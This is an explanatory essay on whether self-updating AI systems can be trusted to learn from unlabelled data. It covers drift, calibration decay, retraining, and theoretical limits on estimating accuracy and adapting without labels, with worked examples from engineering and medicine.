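# Can AI systems be trusted to keep learning without labels? Supervised learning and continuous self-updating compared

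## What supervision provides and what a self-updating system changes

Supervised learning is the usual way to build an AI system for a practical task. Developers give a program many examples with correct answers, and the program adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers come close to the correct ones. The developers then test the program on examples not used in training, release it, and leave the parameters unchanged until the next version. A self-updating system keeps changing its parameters, or a lasting store of memory, after release, using the data it receives and without a person approving each change. Most of that data comes without correct answers.

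A fault detector for ship motors illustrates the difficulty. In *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift*, Tveten and Stakkeland (2024) used data from 45 electric motors on fifteen ships. For each motor, they trained a model to predict the temperature of the windings from power, speed, torque and cooling. The detector raises an alarm when the measured temperature stays well above the prediction for long enough. On several ships the measured temperatures shifted abruptly, in one case settling about seven degrees below the prediction. The cause was maintenance work that had changed the cooling, while the model still predicted temperatures for the old arrangement.

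Without updates, such a model predicts too high a temperature, so a motor can overheat for longer before the alarm sounds. With weaker cooling, the model would predict too low and healthy motors would set off alarms. Tveten and Stakkeland shift the baseline without labels, using a running correction computed from past gaps between prediction and measurement. But a real fault also opens a gap, and a correction that follows the gap too closely hides the fault. They therefore made the correction lag behind the data, assuming that faults develop within hours and that only changes lasting more than a day count as drift.

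Real overheating is too rare to test on, so the test used simulated faults, with 1,000 inserted into the recordings for each scenario. Under a simulated rise in the baseline, the fixed detector gave 189 false alarms and the continuously corrected one gave 4. But the corrected detector missed 95 faults, while the fixed one missed 58, presumably because a detector that raises alarms too readily also catches more faults. Under the fall in temperature that had really occurred, each detector gave 4 false alarms, but the corrected one missed 30 faults and the fixed one missed 68.

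The experimenters could calculate those figures because they knew where the faults were, which nobody knows on a ship. Even telling a harmless change from a fault may take outside knowledge. For wind turbines, *Labelling Drifts in a Fault Detection System for Wind Turbine Maintenance* (2021) describes a platform on which experts record and classify changes in normal behaviour by hand. This leaves open whether people can rely on a system that keeps adjusting itself without receiving correct answers, and how they would find out if they could not.

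### Three jobs that labels do

A label is the correct answer attached to an example. It may come from a person, a measurement, or a later outcome such as a repaid loan. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes the standard setting, in which the learner receives pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) drawn independently from one fixed distribution, where each x is an input and each y is its label.

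Held-out testing relies on the same assumption. Developers set aside part of the labelled data, use the rest however they like, and score the finished model on the part they set aside. Moritz Hardt's *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, treats this split as the device the whole field depends on. It also reports that the ranking of models tends to stay the same from one dataset to another, but their accuracy figures do not, even when the datasets are similar. A held-out score of 95% therefore describes accuracy only on data like the test data.

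People use labels for three purposes in this procedure: to train the model on what its answers should have been, to measure how often it is right, and to decide whether a changed version may replace the one in use. That decision requires comparing both versions against correct answers. Whether a system can do without labels depends on which of these purposes is meant.

For the ship motors, teaching, measuring and replacement each required different information. Teaching needed no extra labelling because the thermometers supplied the correct temperature every minute. Measuring required a list of faults, which only simulation could provide. Replacement required a judgement about which errors matter more, since after a rise in the baseline the corrected detector raises 185 fewer false alarms but misses 37 more faults. Temperature readings can't settle whether a shipowner should accept that trade-off.

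It is hard to reduce the number of labels needed to measure a model's performance. One popular approach is to let another model grade it and to correct the grader's biases with a small number of human labels. Hardt reports that when the model being graded is at least as good as the grader, even the best possible correction saves no more than half of the labels.

Developers can easily neglect the decision whether to replace a deployed model with its updated version. Planners for self-driving cars are updated as new driving logs come in, but Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *ContinualDrive*, observe that evaluations rarely test whether an update improves on the deployed model. Their benchmark compares each update with that model. Across 12 pooled runs of one planner, performance in closed-loop simulation (where the planner's own actions determine what it meets next) fell and stayed down, while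 a common measure of forgetting showed no detectable change. An update can therefore look harmless on one measure and still be worse than the model it replaces. For robots and other embodied systems, *Physical AI* (2026) lists version control and regression testing (rerunning old tests on the new version) as requirements wherever learning changes parameters.

### Drift, forgetting and feedback

The main reason to update at all is drift, a change over time in the data that a model meets. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) defines its three kinds by splitting the joint distribution of inputs and labels in two ways:

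P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y)

In covariate shift, the inputs P(x) change while the right answer for a given input, P(y | x), stays the same. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* gives the example of a blood-glucose monitor trained on data from obese younger men but used by older men who are not obese.

In label shift, P(y) changes while P(x | y) stays the same, as when a disease becomes more common but looks no different on an X-ray. Lipton and colleagues imagine a pneumonia detector trained on data containing 0.1% pneumonia cases. One January, it gives a positive result for 5% of patients. They suspect the true rate is even higher, because a model trained while the disease was rare should tend to predict "healthy" in doubtful cases.

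Concept drift is a change in P(y | x), so the same input now has a different correct answer. In an example from *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a radiologist might have attributed a certain patchy opacity in the lung to bacterial pneumonia before 2020, but after 2020 the label might be COVID-19 pneumonia. The ship motors are another example, since their normal temperature at a given speed and power changed. Concept drift is the worst case for a system without labels because P(x) can stay the same, and then the inputs contain no evidence of the change.

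Some authors call covariate shift "virtual" concept drift (*CaDrift*, 2026), and engineers often use "concept drift" for all three. Drift may happen suddenly, in small increments, or through a period when old and new patterns coexist, and an old pattern may return.

That last possibility makes catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new data, a serious problem. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that the same weights hold old and new knowledge, so adapting them to new data overwrites what the network learned before. Another hazard is a feedback loop, in which a model's outputs change the data that it or its successor later learns from. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) gives the example of a recommender that changes its users' preferences by repeatedly suggesting one sort of content.

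### From frozen models to updates without labels

A frozen model keeps the same parameters from one release to the next. Under periodic retraining, developers regularly replace it, for example every week or month, with a version trained on newer labelled data. Tveten and Stakkeland think this is probably the most common approach in practice. They add that drift can go uncorrected between retraining rounds, and that results become unpredictable when the training window includes data from both before and after a drift.

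Labelling even a small share of new cases can help. *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling* (2026) studies software that recognises devices from their network traffic. A drift detector selected 2.66% of the cases seen in use for labelling. Retraining on those cases improved performance substantially, but not to the level of the best maintenance strategy compared.

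Online learning updates a model continually, with each new example or small batch, rather than in occasional rounds. It avoids the expense of annotation where natural labels exist, meaning outcomes that arrive on their own and show, perhaps imperfectly, whether a prediction was right. Behdin and colleagues describe two commercial cases. Cursor Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit, handles over 400 million requests a day and learns from programmers' reactions, with 1.5 to 2 hours between one release and the next round of learning. It came to show 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. In 2021 Lyft deployed a system that matches drivers to riders and learns from how the matches turn out. It brought in more than $30 million a year in additional revenue. Both sets of figures come from the companies. Natural labels are also useful only as far as they reflect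 what matters, and a programmer can, for example, accept a faulty line of code.

Systems with the least supervision update on unlabelled data alone. Electronic noses, which identify gases from the response pattern of a sensor array, show why this could be useful. Their sensors change with age and contamination, and the common remedy, according to *Sensor Drift Compensation via Olfactory system and Reservoir Computing* (Dong, Li and Yajima, 2026), is to recalibrate with labelled samples. But *Unsupervised Attention-Based Multi-Source Domain Adaptation Framework for Drift Compensation* (2024), discussing a dataset that follows such sensors for 36 months, notes that labels usually come only from the start of data collection. *Assessing Machine Learning Approaches to Address IoT Sensor Drift* (2021) states that retraining needs the true values immediately or very soon afterwards, and that these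 are not available for sensor measurements.

In Dong and colleagues' system, the output classes compete for each incoming reading, and the system learns from the winner as if it were the correct label. Researchers call a label that comes from the model's own prediction a pseudo-label. When the prediction is wrong, the system trains on its own mistake. In simulations on recorded sensor data, the method was more accurate than the baselines, but the researchers needed labels to measure that accuracy.

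Self-supervised pretraining, the first stage in making a large language model, removes human labels from much of the teaching but doesn't change how models are measured and replaced. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in existing text. The text supplies every answer, so in Hardt's account training no longer depends on human annotation. Developers then tune the model, often with human feedback, test it, and freeze its weights before release. Because of that testing, the success of pretraining is not a precedent for updates that take effect untested.

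The source of the labels is also separate from who approves the changes. A system that learns from clicks is self-updating if its changes take effect without anyone's approval, but not if an engineer signs off on each version.

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, sort systems by what changes during use and how long the change lasts:

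| Level | What changes in use | How long it lasts | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen | Nothing | – | A model that handles every query independently |
| In-context | The contents of the current session | Until the session ends | A chatbot whose replies depend on earlier turns |
| Storage-based | An external store that the system writes to and reads from | Across sessions | Memory in chat products |
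| Parameter-based | The system's parameters, such as its weights | Across sessions | Research systems that modify their weights after release |

In their notation, the answer to an input x after turn t of session s comes from a distribution p(· | z, x), where z is the system's internal state at that moment. In a frozen system z never changes, so the same question has the same distribution of answers for every user on every day. Self-updating begins at the storage-based level, because in-context changes are lost when the session ends.

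A system can update itself without changing its weights, so confirming that the weights are the same does not prove that its behaviour is. The agents in *Learning on the Job* (2026), for example, have fixed weights and learn through memory, using feedback they receive after each task. This feedback is either a weak signal, comparable to a customer confirming that the problem is solved, or, after a failure, the correct sequence of actions.

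### Two senses of trust

"Trust" in a system can mean having evidence that it is reliable, such as test results, service records or proofs. It can also mean users' willingness to act on its outputs. Tveten and Stakkeland touch on both when they warn that false alarms make a monitor less trustworthy and create a high risk that people will ignore it. Judging whether a system can safely keep learning requires evidence of reliability, because even a system that users trust may have very little evidence behind it. Lyft's team, quoted by Behdin and colleagues, admitted that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult". Before the global rollout, the team gathered evidence through extensive switchback experiments, which alternate between the old method and the new over successive periods.

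One reason to let systems keep learning is that fixed models lose accuracy as the world changes. Behdin and colleagues argue that training an agent and then freezing it merely postpones this problem. If outcomes keep arriving that show how well the system is doing, there is little justification for ignoring them. Their argument covers only deployments where such a signal exists, so it supports learning from natural labels much more than learning without labels.

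Pacchiardi and colleagues observe that a test before release describes the system only as it was when tested. If the system keeps learning, different users' copies diverge. Ordinary use may weaken safety training or improve one skill at the expense of another, and an attacker may deliberately manipulate what the system learns. Testing after every update would be ideal, but it is infeasible when updates are frequent and differ between users. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore want evaluators to study the whole course of a system's changes, so that people don't end up relying on a version that nobody has tested.

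## How models that stay fixed lose accuracy over time

If a model is frozen after testing, nobody has to rely on an untested version, but the test result goes out of date. Researchers can measure how quickly this happens without waiting years if they have dated records with known outcomes. They train a model on the records up to a certain date and score it on later ones.

Many published accuracy figures come from test records picked at random, so the model trains on cases from the same weeks as the test cases. In *Comparative study of global pooling for pre-departure ship fuel consumption prediction*, Im, Cha and colleagues (2026) object to this practice for models that predict how much fuel a ship will burn. Growth on the hull builds up between cleanings and slows the ship (they cite an estimate that light slime alone raises a frigate's resistance by about 11%), and a random split hides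 this effect. They also cite maritime research in which random splitting raised R², the share of variation that a model explains, by up to 0.19 compared with splitting by date.

### Ageing in simulated deployments

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) split 32 datasets by date for the experiment in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*. The data covered weather in Basel, patient delays at four outpatient facilities, flight delays at 15 US airports and the closing prices of 11 stocks. On each dataset they trained four standard kinds of model: a penalised linear regression, a random forest, gradient-boosted trees and a neural network. They kept only the combinations of model and dataset that predicted well at the start, with R² between 0.7 and 0.9. They also left out datasets with abrupt changes in the quantity being predicted, because it would not be surprising for a model to fail after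 such a change.

For each of the 128 combinations they simulated 20,000 deployments. Each simulation picked a random deployment date t₀, trained the model on the preceding year of data, and tested it on data from dT days later. The result was a ratio of mean squared errors (MSE):

E_rel(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀)

A ratio of 1 means the model is as accurate as when it was new. A ratio of 2 means the squared error has doubled, so the typical error is about 41% larger.

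Accuracy degraded with age in 91% of the combinations. That figure is not a general failure rate for AI models, because 26 of the 32 datasets covered airports or stocks, and the paper does not specify how large a rise in error counted as degradation. The models were also classical ones, which are still common in industry but very different from today's large language models.

How the models decayed is more informative than the percentage. Some lost accuracy slowly, while others worked well for a long time and then failed quickly. On the weather data, a neural network stayed accurate for a year before its error rose sharply, while a linear regression trained on the same data stayed accurate for several years. In some combinations of model and dataset, the median error hardly changed but the gap between good and bad cases widened, so anyone watching only the median would have missed the problem.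 Errors in predicting flight delays and patient waits rose and fell over a 365-day cycle, although the raw data showed no obvious seasonal pattern. A system that updated itself after every bad month would partly be reacting to errors that were going to fall anyway.

A frozen model is a fixed function f, and its expected error is the average of (f(x) − y)² over the joint distribution P(x, y), so that error can change only if P(x, y) does. Vela and colleagues therefore seem to go too far when they conclude that ageing is a separate phenomenon from drift because some models coped with visible drift and others failed on data that looked steady. Some of the failures may also have happened because the models couldn't extrapolate. A random forest averages the outcomes in its training data, so it can never predict a share price above the highest one it trained on, however smoothly the price rises.

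The experiment shows that harmful drift may be invisible in a plot of the data, and that the same drift can severely degrade one model without harming another. Vela and colleagues warn against using data drift alone to decide when to retrain. This is a problem for systems that update without labels, because they have to rely mostly on changes in the inputs.

### Good ranking, wrong probabilities

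A model's probabilities can also become wrong while it still sorts cases correctly. The standard example comes from a study by Davis and colleagues (2017), which *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* summarises. They built several models, including logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, to predict the risk of acute kidney injury during a hospital stay. They trained the models on records of patients admitted to US veterans' hospitals in 2003 and tested them on patients admitted up to 2012.

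The models' ability to rank patients by risk, called discrimination, stayed fairly stable. The usual measure is the c-statistic, or AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who suffers the injury has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the models stayed at roughly 0.75. Calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and actual frequencies, got worse in every model, with all of them increasingly overestimating the risk.

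A hypothetical hospital with 1,000 patients a year shows how both can be true. Its model classes half of them as low-risk and half as high-risk. Ten years later, the groups are the same size, but better care has halved the number of injuries.

| Group | Patients | Predicted risk | Injuries in year 1 | Injuries in year 11 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low risk | 500 | 4% | 20 | 10 |
| High risk | 500 | 12% | 60 | 30 |

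In both years, three quarters of the injuries occur in the high-risk group, and the c-statistic falls only slightly, from 0.64 to 0.63. But the model still predicts 80 injuries when only 40 occur. If the hospital gives a preventive drug to everyone whose predicted risk exceeds 10%, it now treats 500 people whose real risk is 6%.

Halving every prediction is an easy fix that restores the calibration without changing the ranking. But it requires knowing that there were 40 injuries, and that number comes from labels. The inputs are the same in both years, so this concept drift can't be detected from them.

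Real inputs can be misleading. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* also describes the case of EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery. The data covered 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the beginning, 4.1% of patients died and the model's average prediction was 5.6%. By the end, 2.8% died and the average prediction was 7.6%. The model itself had not changed, so its predictions can only have risen because patients looked more likely to die on paper, even though a smaller share of them did. A system that used its own predictions as labels would have learned from an average risk of 7.6% when the actual death rate was 2.8%.

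Calibration can fail in the same way when a model is used at another hospital. In *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification*, a thyroid cancer study, a random forest kept an AUROC of nearly 0.90 on patients from elsewhere, but only about 61 events occurred for every 100 it predicted. Using a model may also worsen its calibration. The study protocol *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* points out that using a risk score in practice changes the link between patients' characteristics and outcomes that the score depends on.

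### Fixed models that held up

Fixed models often decay, but not always. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a review of medical forecasting, describes a study of hospital readmissions in which researchers tested several models on later periods and measured their calibration slopes. The slope is 1 for a well-calibrated model and falls below 1 when the predictions are too extreme. Logistic regression stayed at about 1, while random forests and gradient-boosted trees had slopes between 0.88 and 0.93. But simple models can be poorly calibrated too. The same review reports a slope as high as 1.567 for logistic regression in predicting deaths among dialysis patients.

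Some claims of stability are based only on how well a model ranks patients by risk. The review *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset* reports that one model for intensive-care patients kept an AUROC above 0.80 when tested on later patients. But the veterans' models also kept their ranking ability while their calibration worsened. The review notes that studies of kidney-injury models have seldom reported calibration, so many of these models could have the same problem without anyone having checked.

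The more recent *Impression-regularized finetuning enables small language models to extract cervical spine fractures* tuned small language models on radiology reports from 2017 and tested them on reports from 2018 to 2022, in sliding windows of 90 days. Over those years, the patients' ages, the frequency of fractures, and the length and vocabulary of the reports all changed. The models were scored by F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. With ordinary tuning, the four-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 averaged 0.871 across the windows, and the one-billion-parameter version averaged 0.615. A different tuning method, built around the radiologist's closing summary (the "impression"), raised these averages to 0.893 and 0.750 and made the scores vary less from window to window. These results suggest that a larger model and better initial training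 can provide some of the stability that people hope to get from updating, though the averages don't separate steady decline from ordinary ups and downs.

Broader training data can have a similar effect. Im and colleagues trained one model on the pooled records of 21 ships and tested it on voyages that came after all the training records. Its average error was 8.92%, compared with 11.14% for separate models of each ship. Tuning the pooled model further for each ship brought no improvement, even though the tuning used correct answers, which is a reason not to assume that adaptation always helps. However, this tuning adapted the model to a ship and not to a later date, so the result doesn't show how the pooled model's accuracy would change over time.

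### What retraining with labels adds

All of these measurements of decay depended on knowing the later outcomes. Anyone who can show that a model has decayed therefore has labels, at least in retrospect, and could use them to retrain it. So the fair comparison for a system that updates without labels is a model retrained on labels at intervals. Outperforming a model left unchanged for ten years is only weak evidence for updating without labels.

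Researchers who compared updated models with fixed ones have found benefits ranging from large to barely detectable. *Real-time optimization with online learning for pressure swing adsorption* (de Menezes Rebello et al., 2026) reports a large benefit in a process that separates methane from carbon dioxide. A fast approximate model predicts the methane's purity and helps to choose the operating settings. With 40% carbon dioxide in the incoming gas, the model predicted a purity of 92.31% and the plant value was 92.27%. When the carbon dioxide rose to 50%, the model still predicted 92.31%, but the plant value fell to 76.95%. After retraining and a change of settings, the prediction was 92.17% and the plant value was 90.31%. The gap had shrunk from about 15 percentage points to about 2, but was still larger than the original 0.04.

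*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) found a much less clear benefit for monitors that warn when a robot is about to fail at a task. It compared a monitor whose last stage was refitted repeatedly during use with a frozen copy. The refitted version ranked failures better on four of five simulated test suites, but on the main suite the 95% confidence interval for the improvement reached zero. No monitor was best on every suite.

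Updating a model at all may matter more than the exact method. The emergency-department protocol cites a comparison by Siregar and colleagues in which many of the methods for updating a clinical model brought similar improvements. If a model still ranks well and has lost only its calibration, the update can be very small. Platt scaling, which *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* applies to hospital data, fits a two-parameter curve that converts a model's scores into probabilities. It needs known outcomes, but far fewer than training a new model would.

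How often to retrain depends largely on how quickly the labels arrive. *Look Before You Launch* (2026) describes a system that predicts how fast computing jobs will run on different hardware. Each job's true speed is known once it finishes, so the system can retrain each night on the last 30 days of results, about 750,000 job attempts, with the most recent day held out for testing. Insurance is slower. *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing* (2026) considers only periodic retraining from scratch, partly because frequent changes to models in use might be difficult in such a regulated industry.

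Retraining from scratch also requires the old data. In *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues (2026) note that manufacturers often can't store it because of its volume, their data rules or the limits of their systems. Training only on new data risks catastrophic forgetting. Their method reconstructs examples of the old data from the trained network and mixes them with the new data. They report large gains on public benchmarks and on machining data from the engineering company Bosch. A simpler remedy, which Sen et al. (2023) built for industrial sensors, is to keep a selection of the old data and replay it during training.

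Even an update based on correct answers can do harm. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) cites findings that adding new training data sometimes lowers a model's overall accuracy or makes it worse for the group it already served worst. Hatherley describes a doctor who enters the same symptoms and history for two patients, one before an update and one after, and gets two different diagnoses. The second diagnosis is not more likely to be right just because it came from the newer version. People who work with a model also learn when to rely on it, and an update can make that knowledge unreliable. In research he cites, how well people and model performed together dropped sharply after updates and recovered only once the users had adjusted.

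Vela and colleagues say regular retraining needs three things: a signal that it is time to retrain, a dependable automatic procedure, and constant access to recent correct answers. Engineers can build the procedure, but the signal and the answers both depend on outcomes, which may take years to arrive for a loan or a slow-growing cancer. This delay is the strongest practical argument for learning without labels, because the model may already be wrong before anyone has the data to correct it. Measuring decay cannot show whether unlabelled inputs contain enough information to correct the model in the meantime.

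## What can be learned from unlabelled data: the theory

Suppose a classifier checks 1,000 machines and flags 300 of them as faulty. In one world, those 300 machines are faulty and the other 700 are sound, so the classifier is 100% accurate. In another, none of the machines is faulty, so 300 of its answers are wrong and its accuracy is 70%. The sensor readings, the classifier's outputs and its confidence in each output are the same in both worlds. A program given only this data will estimate the same accuracy in both, so the estimate must be wrong in at least one. Checking a million more machines would not help, because both worlds would again produce the same readings.

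Older labelled data cannot show by itself whether a pattern of readings still indicates a fault, because maintenance may since have made that pattern normal, as happened with the temperatures of some ship motors.

### When developers can know accuracy without labels

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove a general version of this result. They call the labelled data from before release the source and the data met in use the target. They suppose that developers know exactly the joint distribution of source inputs and labels, pₛ(x, y), and the distribution of target inputs, pₜ(x). Their Proposition 1 shows that developers can then determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier on the target if and only if this knowledge, together with their assumptions about the shift, allows only one pₜ(y | x), the probability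 of each label for a given target input.

If only one version of pₜ(y | x) fits everything the developers know, they can calculate the error directly. To prove the converse, Garg and colleagues suppose that two different versions fit. With two possible answers, 0 and 1, the versions must give 1 different probabilities for some inputs. They choose a classifier that answers 0 where the first version makes 1 more likely than the second does, and 1 where the first makes it less likely. This classifier makes more mistakes under the first version than under the second, although the available data are identical. Some other classifier might happen to be equally accurate under both, so the result applies to methods meant to work for any classifier.

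It follows (their Corollary 1) that no method of estimating accuracy without target labels can work for every kind of shift. Each method depends on an assumption about what has changed, even if its designers never state it.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) had earlier reached a similar conclusion about learning. It studied three assumptions: that source and target inputs are similar, that some classifier of the kind under consideration does well on both, and that the right answer for a given input stays the same (covariate shift). If either of the first two fails, the remaining assumptions cannot guarantee successful learning for any algorithm that has no labelled examples from the target.

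### Covariate shift and reweighting

If only the mix of inputs has changed, developers can reuse their old labelled cases by giving more weight to the kinds that have become more common. Take the blood-glucose monitor trained mostly on younger men. Suppose that 80% of the men in the training data were young, and that the monitor was badly wrong for 5% of the young men and 15% of the older ones. Its overall error rate was 7%. If half of its users are now older, each young man's case should count 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times and each older man's case 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times. The estimated error rate rises to 10%, and nobody has had to label a new case. In general,

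error on target = average over source cases of [pₜ(x)/pₛ(x)] × 1(f(x) ≠ y)

where the last factor is 1 if the classifier f is wrong and 0 if it is right. Developers can also use these weights to retrain the model.

Reweighting works only if every kind of input in the target also occurs in the source. If the training data contains no women, for example, no reweighting can make it represent them. Even when the source covers every kind of input, developers have only finite samples, not the perfect knowledge that Garg and colleagues assume. Ben-David and colleagues prove that there are pairs of tasks with indistinguishable input data in which reweighting greatly improves learning on one and badly damages it on the other. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, find that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples needed grows without limit as the set of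 possible inputs grows. But they also prove that in some settings most of those examples can be unlabelled, which reduces the labelling required.

### Label shift and its hidden assumption

Under label shift, where each class still looks the same as before, developers can work out how common each class has become from the classifier's known error rates. Suppose a fault detector flags 90% of faulty machines (its true-positive rate) and 20% of sound ones (its false-positive rate). It now flags 41% of all machines. If π is the share of machines that are faulty,

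0.41 = 0.9π + 0.2(1 − π)

so π = 0.21/0.7 = 30%. The detector is often wrong about individual machines, but the estimate allows for its errors.

Lipton and colleagues extend this calculation to any number of classes by replacing the two rates with a table of how often the classifier gives each answer to each true class. They prove that the estimate approaches the true proportions as the data grow, even if the classifier is biased or poorly calibrated. For this to hold, the training data must include every class, and the classifier's pattern of answers must differ enough between classes for the equations to have a single solution. A weak classifier makes the estimate less precise. In the two-class case, sampling error in the share flagged is divided by the difference between the two rates. An error of one percentage point becomes 1.4 points with rates of 90% and 20%, but 10 points with rates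 of 55% and 45%.

The calculation carries the old error rates over to the new data. This is justified if faulty machines still produce the same readings as before, because the classifier's answer depends only on the readings. But suppose a new type of fault is harder to detect, and the true-positive rate has fallen to 0.55. If 60% of machines are now faulty, the detector flags

0.55 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.41

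of them, the same 41% as before. The developers would conclude that 30% of machines are faulty when the real figure is twice as high.

To see how much depends on the assumption, suppose that the detector's only input is a sensor that is either on or off, and that it flags a machine whenever the sensor is on. In the development data, 10% of machines were faulty, the detector flagged 27%, and it was 81% accurate. Now it flags 41%. Three explanations fit this data equally well:

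| Explanation | Faulty machines per 1,000 | Accuracy now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Covariate shift: the chance of a fault for a given sensor reading is unchanged | 145 | 72% |
| Label shift: the sensor responds to faulty and sound machines as before | 300 | 83% |
| The sensor detects 55% of faults instead of 90% | 600 | 65% |

The developers can't tell whether the detector has become better or worse. Garg and colleagues prove the same point about covariate and label shift using an example with two overlapping bell curves, where every classifier's error rate depends on which kind of shift is assumed.

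Knowing what causes what can help in choosing between the assumptions. Lipton and colleagues note that label shift suits cases in which the label causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms, while covariate shift suits cases in which the inputs cause the label. Faults cause sensor readings, so label shift is the more natural assumption for the detector. But a sensor can age, and then neither assumption is true.

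Calibration can also be estimated in this way. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, 2023) reweights labelled source cases by how much more or less common each class has become. The estimates were reliable on image collections resampled to create label shift, and using the true class proportions improved them. The method would fail for the hypothetical hospital where better care halved the number of kidney injuries. The inputs there did not change, so the method would estimate that injuries were as common as before and that the model was still well calibrated.

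### Gradual shift and self-training

If the data change in small steps, a system can try to adapt at each step, while most of its answers are still right. *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020) analyses one such method, gradual self-training. A model trained on labelled data assigns pseudo-labels to the next batch of unlabelled data. A new model trains on those pseudo-labels and then labels the following batch, and so on.

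One test of gradual self-training used portraits of high school seniors taken between 1905 and 1973, with the task of classifying gender. A network trained on the earliest 2,000 pictures was 98% accurate on other pictures from those years but only 75% accurate on the latest 2,000. Self-training directly on the latest pictures raised this to 77%. Gradual self-training, which worked through the 14,000 pictures in between in order of date, raised it to 84%. On handwritten digits rotated by up to 60 degrees, the fixed network was 32% accurate, compared with 33% after direct self-training and 88% after gradual self-training.

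Kumar and colleagues also prove a guarantee for linear classifiers. It requires that at every step some linear classifier can separate most cases of the two classes with a margin, meaning a gap between the cases and the boundary. Within each class, cases must move by less than that margin from one step to the next. The proportions of the two classes must stay constant, which rules out label shift. If r is the size of the movement as a fraction of the margin, one round of self-training gives

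new loss ≤ [2/(1 − r)] × old loss + α* + a sampling term

Here the loss is a measure between 0 and 1 that is never smaller than the error rate, and α* is the loss of the best linear classifier on the new data. The sampling term shrinks as the number of unlabelled cases grows. The important part is the multiplier, which is at least 2. Over T steps, with unlimited unlabelled data, the guarantee becomes

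final loss ≤ [2/(1 − r)]^(T+1) × initial loss

Suppose the initial loss is 0.001 and each step is half the margin, so the multiplier is 4. After three steps the guarantee allows a loss of 0.256. After four it allows 1.024, which is above the maximum possible loss, so it no longer limits the loss at all.

Kumar and colleagues construct a sequence of shifts in which the loss does grow exponentially, as the bound allows, even with unlimited unlabelled data. It starts at 0.001 and reaches at least 0.5 within 20 steps. They also describe a case in which the model ends up with the best possible classifier for the final data. This requires that each class forms a round, bell-shaped cloud of points, that the clouds move slowly enough, and that the first classifier is nearly optimal. Real data rarely have such a simple shape.

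Self-training can make a model worse even when the data haven't changed. Kumar and colleagues show that one round can double the loss of an imperfect model, while the loss of a frozen model would have stayed the same. A system that updates on a fixed schedule, whether or not the data have drifted, takes this risk with every update.

Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, derive a bound in which each step adds to the error and does not multiply it:

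final error ≤ ε₀ + O(TΔ + T/√n) + Õ(1/√(nT))

Here ε₀ is the error on the source, n is the number of cases in each batch, and Δ is the average distance between the distributions at consecutive steps. O leaves out constant factors, and Õ also leaves out logarithmic ones. The product TΔ is the total distance the data have moved. For a given total distance, taking more steps increases the T/√n term and reduces the last term, so an intermediate number of steps is best. Engineers can choose the number of steps by setting how often the system updates, though they can't control how far the data drift.

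This bound limits the damage from self-training, but it doesn't show that self-training is better than leaving the model alone. Wang and colleagues derive it from a lemma that any fixed classifier's error changes between two distributions by at most a constant times the distance between them. A frozen model therefore has a guarantee of the same form, without the sampling terms. No one can calculate Δ from operational data, because it measures movement in the inputs and labels together. The case for gradual self-training rests mainly on Kumar and colleagues' results and on experiments.

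The inputs themselves must also change gradually, not just the proportions in which they are mixed. In another test, Kumar and colleagues kept every digit either nearly upright or rotated by 55 to 60 degrees, and slowly increased the proportion of rotated ones. The model had no images at intermediate angles to learn from, and gradual self-training reached 33.5% accuracy, compared with 33.0% for direct self-training. A factory that replaces its old sensors with a very different type, one machine at a time, could have the same problem.

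### How many labels an audit needs

A label from any one of the 300 flagged machines would distinguish the two worlds at the start of this section. In practice there are many more possibilities, and the number of labels needed depends on what people want to know. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) calculates this number for classifiers that return a set of plausible answers when they are unsure. The goal is for the set to include the right answer at least 90% of the time for each class separately. This is more demanding than an average of 90% over all cases, which can hide a rare class that the classifier almost always misses.

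The classifier scores each possible answer, with lower scores meaning a better fit, and outputs the set of answers whose scores are at or below the thresholds for their classes. If every threshold were infinite, every set would contain every answer, which would meet the goal without any labels but make the sets useless.

Han and colleagues prove that a rule without target labels may need larger sets to be safe. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 inputs clearly belong to class c and another 200 are doubtful. In one world all 200 doubtful inputs belong to c, and in the other none do. In the first world, the rule must include c for at least 225 (90%) of the 250 inputs that belong to it, so at least 175 of these must be doubtful ones. Since the inputs are the same in both worlds, the rule must also include c for those 175 in the second, where none of them belong to it. More unlabelled data would not let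 the rule avoid these unnecessary inclusions.

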